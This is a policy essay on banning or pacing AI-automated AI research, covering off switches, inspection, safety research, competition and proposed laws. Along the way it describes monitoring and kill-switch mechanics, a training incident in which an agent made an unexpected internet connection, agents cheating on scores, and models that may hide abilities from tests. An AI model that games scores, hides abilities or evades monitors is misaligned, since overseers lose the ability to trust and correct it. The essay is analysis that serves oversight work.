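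The summer pause is more relevant to a ban on one activity, because OpenAI had to stop some work and let the rest continue. It first paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed them one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Many jobs involving its new Astra model had still not resumed by 18 August, several weeks later. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A ban on automated research would be much more complicated than stopping everything, because it would require similar sorting, by purpose instead of risk, indefinitely.

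OpenAI's Control Room software can now stop a research model's output to an individual job within 35 seconds of an instruction. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a monitoring system sends Control Room the job's number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which arises because the permissions are stored temporarily elsewhere in the system.

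If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the models it covers stop producing output until it is working again. This is useful to a regulator because a company that disabled Control Room to break the rules would only halt its own research, whereas it could gain by disabling most other monitoring systems.

The switch is no longer the slowest part. According to 吴 (2026), *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report from Chinese state television, an alarm went off within 15 minutes in the September incident and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they ended the training job only after two and a half hours. If they spent most of that time working out what had happened, a faster switch would have saved very little. People would probably take even longer to decide whether an agent had broken a ban on automated research, because there would be no sign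 as clear as an unexpected internet connection.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume, which it said it would do "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. A regulator would need the power to make both decisions, and would be wise to test the off switch without warning. OpenAI has moved some way towards accepting outside conditions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores.) A regulator could ask for the same documentation to state which parts of the run were designed by AI agents.

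### Which definitions an inspector could check

No regulator has routine access to frontier developers' logs today. If one did, it could use existing technology to check compliance with a ban much better under some definitions of AI improving AI than under others.

| What the law restricts | What an inspector could establish now | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system: one AI improving another | Whether agents changed training code or data | The same thing at thousands of small developers |
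| Steps without human approval | Who approved each large training run | Whether the approver understood it |
| AI's share of the work | How many tasks staff gave to agents | How much of the research those tasks represent |
| Gain in capability | How much better the new model is, once it exists | How much of the gain came from AI |
| Computing power | The size of a large training run | How much went to AI-driven research |
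| Ability to automate research | How a model scores on research tasks | Abilities that the tests miss or the model hides |

A strict ban on one AI improving another would be the easiest of these to enforce against a frontier developer. When AI writes most of a company's code, an inspector with the logs could find a violation within hours. The problem is that such a ban forbids so much. Caps on AI's share of the work or on gains in capability are far more moderate, but nobody can check them today because both depend on working out how much AI contributed.

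A rule requiring a person to understand and approve every large training run is the most practical to check. Such runs use too many chips to hide easily, and an inspector can question whoever approved the run.

A ban on fully closed loops would be harder to enforce than it looks, because an inspector would have to show that no person made any decision that mattered, and a company could nearly always produce someone who says they did. Legislators could reverse the burden of proof, as the scientists in Beijing suggested for their red lines. The company would have to keep a record of who decided what and why, and a large training run without that record would itself be a violation. Inspectors could check whether the record exists, but it would be hard to tell whether the people named in it made the decisions or only signed off on them.

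## Objections about safety research, competition and effect

Even if inspectors could verify compliance with a ban, it might do more harm than good. Critics expect a ban to slow safety research, help rivals who ignore it, gain little time, drive the work into secrecy and delay the benefits of AI. Some of these problems would arise under any ban, and others only if a single country adopted it or legislators drafted it badly.

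### Safety research would lose its AI help

Developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research that makes later systems safe. Most of it is *alignment* research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that human alignment researchers are too few and work too slowly. He wants the world to be able to slow AI development, largely to give automated alignment research time to succeed, but a ban on all automated research would stop that research too.

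Two experiments at Anthropic suggest what safety researchers would lose under a ban. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one from April 2026, in which nine copies of Claude worked on a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI cleverer than themselves. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher tries to get the strong model to do as well as it could have with a perfect teacher. Two human researchers spent seven days on this and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that ideal. After five more days, the copies of Claude had closed 97% of it, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks they had not worked on, and 47% on coding tasks. But it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models.

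In the second experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for ways to correct ten faults in small models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, got a score and tried again, for up to two days. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven faults that the people worked on, the agents beat the best human method, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the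 people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

Chen and colleagues also tried this on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. The resulting model scored 65% in a broad audit of its behaviour, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. A strict ban would forbid this experiment because one AI was improving another.

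The loss could matter a great deal if safety research works. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on, while its research on more capable models continues at full speed. In the model, this reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. These figures follow from the risks Gan assumes, so they are not a forecast.

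But AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable, and probably by more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues share this worry. Some dangerous faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to find out whether a fix works, whereas they can test coding skill quickly. Suppose AI made capability research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast. Each step in capability would then come with only two-thirds as much safety research as it would without AI. In this example, a ban would slow safety research but leave it less far behind capability research.

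Automated safety research could also mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even agents with no hidden aims could produce a convincing but wrong verdict that the next model is safe. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would do something catastrophic, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and must judge how much the results prove, which people often do badly. Because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors would tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice.

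Agents that share weights and training data would also tend to make the same mistakes. If three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but could miss it as often as one time in ten if they share a blind spot. Someone who wrongly assumed the tests were independent could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

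The game theorist Vincent Conitzer thinks that fully automating alignment research is almost a contradiction in terms. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that building the AI to do this research would be the last alignment work people did, and he doubts they would do it well.

These are good reasons not to let AI decide whether its successor is safe, but they do little to justify banning agents that correct flattery in small models, where people choose the tests and can check the results. The objection therefore applies to any ban without an exception for safety work, whether one country adopts it or all do.

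### Exempting safety research

A company could easily misuse an exemption for safety research. The agents that corrected faults in small models worked much like Karpathy's autoresearch but were scored differently. If a company replaced the honesty tests with coding tests, its automated safety researcher would become an automated capability researcher. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the incentive to do so will be extremely strong.

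Honest safety work can also make models more capable. Claude Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples for its work on Opus, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands. If the same approach worked for other skills, it would make training cheaper in general. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing the rules before anyone knows how safety research will work, unless safety work also advances capability.

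A narrow exemption might still be practical. The regulator could approve a list of safety scores that agents may try to improve, and an inspector could check the logs to see which score an agent was working on. Chen and colleagues already reject any method that makes a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A regulator could also reject methods that make a model significantly better at these tasks.

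Cheating has been uncommon so far. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to read the code before each run and search the agents' records afterwards, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had run the same method again to try to get a better score by chance. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A company that wanted to abuse the exemption would control both the agents and the monitors, so inspectors would need their own monitors.

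An exemption this narrow would not cover the open-ended search for dangers that nobody has thought of, because no score exists for that work. People would have to do it themselves, though if Bowkis and colleagues are right, people should probably do most of it anyway.

### Falling behind a rival

A country or company that obeys a ban could fall behind one that doesn't. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

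In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could work. For that, several leading companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Anthropic conceded that earlier arms control took decades to build, that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that Anthropic never mentioned China, which may be the biggest obstacle. The American lead depends mainly on better access to chips, and China is determined to close that gap. Goldstein thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage, but he still sees a case for trying.

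Competition between countries is a more serious objection than competition between companies in the same country, because a national law would bind all of those companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The lead would last longer if the United States banned only automated research. It would last about 15 months if American companies continued at 60% of today's pace and Chinese companies advanced at today's American pace. The 60% figure is what METR's tentative estimates imply for Anthropic.

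That isn't long if the country that gets ahead can keep its advantage for good. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this drawback. He takes seriously the possibility that an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance, and doubts that it is safe to ignore that possibility just because extinction would be worse.

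### Conitzer's game

Whether restraint makes sense depends on how dangerous self-improvement is and on what the other side does. Conitzer models this as a simple game in which two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, but each process started does expected damage *r* to both players.

If both players start a process, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0. In the last column of the table, Conitzer assumes instead that a second process adds no further damage.

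| Payoff to player A | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 | r = 3/2, second process adds no damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only A starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only B starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three columns, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r whatever B does, so A does better by starting if r is below 1 and by holding back if r is above 1. When r is between 1/2 and 1, the players are in a Prisoner's Dilemma: each gains by starting, but both would be better off if neither did. When r is below 1/2, both gain if both start, so a ban would be a mistake.

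The last column describes a world in which self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. If B holds back, A should too, because starting would lower A's payoff by half a point. If B has already started, A faces the full danger anyway, so it should start too and get the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but once one has, the other loses nothing by doing the same.

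He thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose a second process adds a fraction *s* of the damage the first does. If a rival has already started, A should hold back only if s × r is above 1. With r at 3/2, A should hold back only if the second process would add more than two-thirds as much damage as the first. The argument that "they will do it anyway" can therefore be sound even when self-improvement is terrible for everyone.

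The two games would need different agreements. In the Stag Hunt, each side would hold back if it knew the other had not started, so inspections alone might be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a side would want to start even if it knew its rival was holding back, so the agreement would also need penalties. With r at 3/4, a penalty worth more than 1/4 would remove that incentive.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes ahead, 60% if its rival wins the race and 10% if both go slowly. The first country should race if its rival is racing, but if the rival is going slowly, racing would add 40 percentage points of risk. He warns that officials may cause a race by assuming the other side will cheat.

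Both men assume the players agree on the danger, at least at first. But a government that thinks r is 1/4 will start regardless of what its rival does, and will not want a treaty either. Washington's and Beijing's beliefs about the danger therefore matter as much as whether they trust each other.

### Contacts between the United States and China

The two governments talked about AI more in the second half of 2026 than Goldstein's June article would have suggested. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details,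 while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

The clearest sign of concern in Beijing was an essay published in November by *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

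In terms of Conitzer's game, the essay suggests that some people close to China's leadership put r fairly high. It doesn't show much more than that, because it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, and China is behind, so it has less to lose than the United States from a rule that slows the leader. Neither government has promised to limit automated research. Still, Goldstein's prediction that China won't take part looks less certain than it did in June.

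In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, the United States and China regulate AI jointly. *Introducing Plan A* explains that analysts tell the American president that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage, and the president responds by proposing a shared regime. A shared regime is the right answer to the competition objection, which is strong against a national ban but much weaker against an international one that both sides can check. But a scenario can assume that China accepts the proposal without showing that it would.

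### Progress would continue without AI's help

Even if every country obeyed a ban, people would keep improving AI and companies would keep buying chips. People did nearly all the research that has made training more efficient so far. If that research continued at the pace in a 2024 estimate that Carlsmith cites, in two years a developer could match today's models with an eighth of the computing power.

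Some supporters of a wider ban accept this objection and conclude that governments should also restrict human research. *Why a research ban?*, a companion page to the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a single 2017 paper made it practical to train today's kind of language model. A few more discoveries like that, whether by people or AI agents, could make superintelligence much harder to prevent.

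The more AI would have sped up AI research, the more a ban on its use would delay progress. The objection is therefore strong if automated research remains a modest help, but weak if it leads to an intelligence explosion. Most supporters of a ban want to prevent such an explosion, so they can accept that a ban would cause little delay if one was never going to happen.

Better drafting would not remove the objection, because any ban that covers only AI's work leaves human progress alone.

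### Secret projects

A ban could also drive automated research into secrecy. Carlsmith calculates that, at the current rate of improvement in methods, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could take a little over two years to catch up with a leader who had stopped. A project with a hundredth as much computing power as the leader would need about four and a half years.

Those figures apply to a complete halt. Under a ban on automated research, legal developers would keep improving their methods, so the secret project would have to catch up with them. If AI let it improve its methods twice as fast as they did, it would still need a little over two years to make up for having a tenth of their computing power. If AI made it only 20% faster, it would need about 11 years. Both estimates favor the secret project, because they assume it could match the whole industry's pace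 of discovery with far fewer chips for experiments.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could enforce a research ban within its own territory. Governments already forbid some research on dangerous viruses and chemical weapons, and serious enforcement deters most people. He is much less optimistic that a government could detect secret research in another country. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was working on better algorithms, inspectors would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. He thinks a large group of countries could use limits on computing power to keep dangerous AI from appearing for at least a few years, but he seriously doubts they could do so for decades.

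A badly drafted ban could also leave the public knowing less about automated research than it does today. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Under a ban, those figures could become evidence of a crime, so the companies would have good reason to stop collecting them. Legislators could avoid this by requiring companies to keep the records and by protecting those who promptly report their own mistakes.

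### A jump when the ban ends

A temporary ban might only delay the acceleration and make it more sudden. The forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* makes this argument about a pause in AI development. A reader who disputed much of the essay agreed that rapid change becomes more likely if governments stop AI temporarily and then remove all limits.

The problem could be worse for a ban on automated research than for a complete halt. Companies would keep buying chips and training better models for their customers, and a model that is better at writing software for banks is usually also better at writing training code. Suppose the ban lasted five years, and by then AI could make research ten times as fast. The pace could then rise tenfold within weeks of the ban ending, rather than over several years as it would have without a ban.

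But a government doesn't have to lift all its limits at once. It could let agents run small experiments first, then larger ones, and stop if something went wrong. Carlsmith would rather have limits that continue to apply at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to meet the standard for the next level. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which the race resumes. The objection applies most to a moratorium that ends on a fixed date, but it also applies to a permanent ban if the next government might suddenly repeal it.

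### Lost benefits

Delay has a downside even if everything else goes well, because about 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today and concluded that a delay of more than a few years would generally be bad for them. This holds even if the initial danger is very high, because the result depends on how quickly the danger falls while people wait.

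Carlsmith also counts future generations, so he compares the risk from AI with the risk that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation in the meantime, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. On these figures, another year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of extra safety research to pass this test easily, and is less sure about later decades.

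His test supports a ban for as long as it keeps making AI safer. It counts against a ban that would last until somebody proves AI safe beyond doubt, or one that gives safety researchers more time but takes away the tools they need to use that time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* goes further, writing that anyone who expects AI to turn out well with feasible precautions should see stopping now as an "opportunity cost catastrophe". That follows if the expectation is right, but most supporters of a ban don't share it.

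The loss may be smaller than it looks, because companies could put their researchers and chips to other uses. Fist and Khan, policy analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that temporary limits on automated research need not slow innovation overall. The companies could help other industries to use existing AI, build specialised tools such as AlphaFold or work on defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Fist and Khan worry more that politicians will wait for a crisis and then pass something "ill-thought-out or even draconian". Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also keep everyone else from getting more computing power. The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar fault, because it forbids models that are *able* to speed up AI research, whatever they are used for.

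### A regulator with too much power

Whoever decides which research may go ahead could abuse that power. Carlsmith considers this risk familiar and manageable within one country. America's aviation regulator can ground unsafe aeroplanes without building any itself, and several manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could work the same way.

An international regulator would be harder to keep neutral. To judge whether a new American model is safe, its staff might have to study the company's most valuable secrets, and the United States would assume that Chinese staff would pass them on. Governments might avoid this problem by merging their work into one shared project or by letting the strongest country enforce the rules on everyone else. Carlsmith fears both outcomes, because whoever controlled the project would also control the most powerful AI. A national ban could concentrate power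 in a similar way if it exempted the government's own military research.

Power could also become concentrated without a ban. Fist and Khan point out that companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and faster research would widen the gap between those models and everyone else's. A ban that worked would keep that gap small, so the objection that a ban would concentrate power is strongest against an exclusive international project and weakest against a national regulator that builds no AI.

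### What Americans told pollsters

In 2024 a commenter told ControlAI that its rule would be too unpopular to pass. An Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026 may weaken that objection. In it, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, Ortutay and Sanders report, so the public seems less persuaded by the competition argument than the president is.

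In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that people worried much more about others using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humans. A ban on automated research would address harmful use only indirectly, by delaying more capable models.

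According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A ban on automated research that left other development alone would fit that preference well. Still, these results are about AI in general. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly may never have heard that AI helps build AI, and could change their mind after hearing that a ban might also slow safety research or help China.

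## Measures that stop short of a ban

Many people who fear that AI research could move too fast would not ban companies from automating it. Some only want the government to know how far automation has gone. Others want a way to slow the industry down if the danger grows. Frontier developers have also written rules for themselves.

### Reporting to the government

In Congress, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would give new duties to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, CAISI would track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own and would have to test that ability directly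 when it evaluates a frontier model before release. Its evaluators could ask a company for internal figures, such as estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and for an explanation of how the company calculated them.

Such figures would be more useful if every company calculated them the same way. Anthropic reports the share of its research work that AI leads, while OpenAI reports how often agents finish the tasks they are given, so nobody can tell from the two figures which company has automated more. CAISI could ask both for the same measure. But the sponsors describe only a power to request figures, and Whitesides says it would apply when developers "partner with federal evaluators". A company that wanted to hide a jump in automation might refuse the request or end the partnership. The bill also would not require any company to slow down, whatever the figures showed.

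*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), reviews several related bills. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report on any unreleased model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can automate or greatly speed up AI research. Read literally, this would exempt an agent that speeds up research because a researcher told it to, which describes nearly all of today's agents. The existing state laws, in California and New York, are weaker. According to IFP, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

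IFP wants companies to publish much more, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed and how often people review agents' work, but it does not recommend making this compulsory. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that set out how a model should behave. This is hard to reconcile with IFP's own view that the information is extraordinarily important to the public and that the commercial and geopolitical worries about publishing it are manageable. If publication were voluntary, the company that had automated the most would have the strongest reason to withhold this information.

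Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, think governments should consider requiring companies to report to officials and auditors. They would like to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running agents. Economists need that breakdown to estimate *r*, the balance between the growth of the AI workforce and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. They could then use *r* to judge whether AI progress could become self-reinforcing.

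They also suggest that independent evaluators test a system before a company starts using it internally, or that auditors work inside the company, as federal inspectors do at nuclear power stations. Testing before internal use would delay the use of a new model to develop its successor. It would prevent that use only if the evaluators could refuse permission, which would make the rule a licensing requirement.

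### Preparing to slow down

IFP doubts that the evidence yet justifies slowing automated research, but it thinks the government should prepare because leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

IFP chose its 23 recommendations to be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. They also had to target only serious and irreversible harms, without interfering with the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse. A strict ban on using AI to improve AI would not meet most of these criteria.

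Much of the list would give the government better information and tools. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year and could place its own staff inside frontier companies. It would also lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology, including a data centre whose work outsiders could fully check. Intelligence agencies would look for ways to monitor computing power in countries that don't cooperate. The United States would tighten its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to lengthen its lead, and use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines. IFP hopes a longer lead would give the United States time and leverage, but China may not want to discuss limits with a country that is trying to hold it back.

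The recommendation closest to a restriction would have CAISI draft guidelines for a sudden acceleration. These would cover thresholds for unacceptable risk, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how companies should divide their resources between capability and safety. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers to safety work, defences or customer products.

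Suppose the threshold were research at five times its 2025 pace. A company at three times the 2025 pace could carry on as before, and one that reached six times that pace would have to consider moving some resources elsewhere. Both could still use agents to build their next models. IFP accepts this and says AI might improve much faster than today even under deliberate pacing. Its plan also relies on incentives, which would have to be very large to persuade a company that believed it was about to win the race.

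Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, one of Chan's co-authors, compares the AI industry in *Import AI 468* to a car with an accelerator but no brake and few instruments. He thinks ideas like IFP's would supply the missing parts. Someone would still have to decide when to slow AI development.

Chan and colleagues list some stronger options. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, make companies keep some automated research on networks with no outside connection, or arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs in an emergency. Chan and colleagues only ask policymakers to consider these steps, and they don't propose numbers.

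One advantage of a limit on the pace of progress over a ban on AI's contribution is that a regulator would not have to work out which gains came from AI. Suppose a law barred companies from improving their models more than 1.5 times as fast as they did before late 2025. If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its pace, the company would have to slow down by a quarter, by whatever means it chose. But the limit would restrict human researchers too, and like any limit on gains, it would apply late. AI agents could also still do all of the research at the permitted pace, so the limit would give society time to adapt without ensuring that anyone at the company understood how the models worked.

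### Anthropic's conditions for a slowdown

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says the company would like the world to be able to slow AI down. It argues that AI is taking over the labour of research and has begun to take over some of the judgement. In one regular test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small model. The best Claude model made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and a newer one made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

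The evidence about judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step in a project, and showed its models only the work up to that point. Its newest model suggested a better step than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The judge was another copy of Claude, which could see how the project had turned out. The choice of moments also favoured the models. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

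Favaro and Clark think the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the work and people still set the direction. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will build its successors alone and small faults will accumulate until people lose control.

Anthropic wrote that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it did not ask for a ban. Besides agreement among companies in several countries, a credible pause would need a trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to settle disputes. Anthropic promised to research such a system but did not propose any of these three. Its pledge will therefore not require it to slow down or pause until other companies and governments have agreed on all of them.

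Anthropic considered stopping alone, which it could do immediately, but thought this would achieve little because a competitor would take the lead and the world would be no closer to an agreement. Its business plan also makes a pause less likely. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's stock-market filing treats "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business, and in it Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company can want a global slowdown and still race until one is agreed, but shareholders who bought into that plan are unlikely to push for a pause.

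### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI research at the frontier. The signers believe AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that no company or country will slow down alone. They neither asked anyone to slow down now nor proposed a ban on automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

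The list grew to more than 1,300 names and includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day and counted 267 anonymous signers out of 1,134. Mowshowitz cites an early estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

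The signers disagree about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to design the system voluntarily before the government steps in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. The signatures show that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not how many would use it.

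Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement progress but thought it understated the danger. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also prefers that wording but thinks the word "stop" would have driven away many signers. He is probably right, since Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

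In September, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to negotiate a shared pacing framework immediately, with independent checks (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. Companies could start without waiting for Congress, but the framework would bind only those that joined, and competition law might hinder it. Geoff Penington, a signer from OpenAI, warned that a coordinated slowdown raises many antitrust issues.

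*Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark describes in his newsletter, suggests how much such a framework would depend on trust. It presents a mathematical model of two companies developing a technology. The more powerful they make it, the more likely a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Neither knows whether its rival would stop after seeing it stop or keep racing, so stopping first is risky. If the companies trust each other very little, they always race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

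At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can make an early stop less likely, until detection becomes fast enough to make stopping safe. A company that can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped may decide to wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Occasional reports may therefore not be enough for a slowdown, and companies may need something closer to a continuous check on each other's chips.

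### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, came close to a conditional ban. The company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

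The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is to observe or expect progress at double the earlier rate, if automation plausibly explains much of the change and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year of progress were equivalent to 9 times as much computing power, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to 81 times as much (9 × 9).

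At this level, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles. It also plans to pursue ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews. None of these safeguards limits how much research the agents do, though the logs would be very useful to an inspector enforcing a ban.

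The policy also recommends that, at this level, every developer be able to make a strong case that its models have no dangerous goals and that not even its chief executive could misuse them to cause a catastrophe. If developers had to stop until they could make that case, the threshold would work as a conditional ban. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard unilaterally, though it would strongly consider pausing if that would make its models safer.

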